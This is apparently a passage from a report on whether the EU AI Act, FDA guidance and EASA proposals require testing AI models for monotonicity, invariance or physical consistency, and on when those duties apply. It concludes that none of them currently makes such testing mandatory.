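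Article 15 doesn't mention monotonicity or invariance, and it leaves open how to measure robustness. One could still argue that a credit score that falls when income rises is an inconsistency under the article. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level of robustness to a system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Monotone constraints are already common in credit scoring, so a lender that doesn't use them might have to explain why. No court has tested this reading, since the duties don't yet apply.

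An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft that FDA says is meant to recommend what manufacturers should document when they apply to market a device, and how they should manage the device from design to maintenance. The draft is marked "Not for implementation" and its recommendations are non-binding, so it can't oblige a manufacturer to test whether predicted risk rises as a patient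 gets worse.

The FDA's final guidance on later changes to a model is also a recommendation. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes intended changes, and how it will test them, before making them. Retraining a network to remove a violation is one such change. The new network may break rules that the old one kept, so a sensible plan would repeat every rule test after each retraining.

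Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers the learning process in more detail. It introduces learning assurance, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in training, so that the system meets its requirements. If a manufacturer lists "advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead" as a requirement, it must produce evidence that the system follows that rule, so the assurance depends heavily on which rules the manufacturer lists.

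In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The specifications are still proposals, so manufacturers don't yet have to follow them.

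None of these texts therefore currently makes it mandatory to test a model for monotonicity, invariance or physical consistency. A proof that a network prevents collisions would not be enough for EASA on its own, because the proposed framework also covers human factors and ethics. A manufacturer would also have to show, for example, that pilots can understand the advice and act on it in time.
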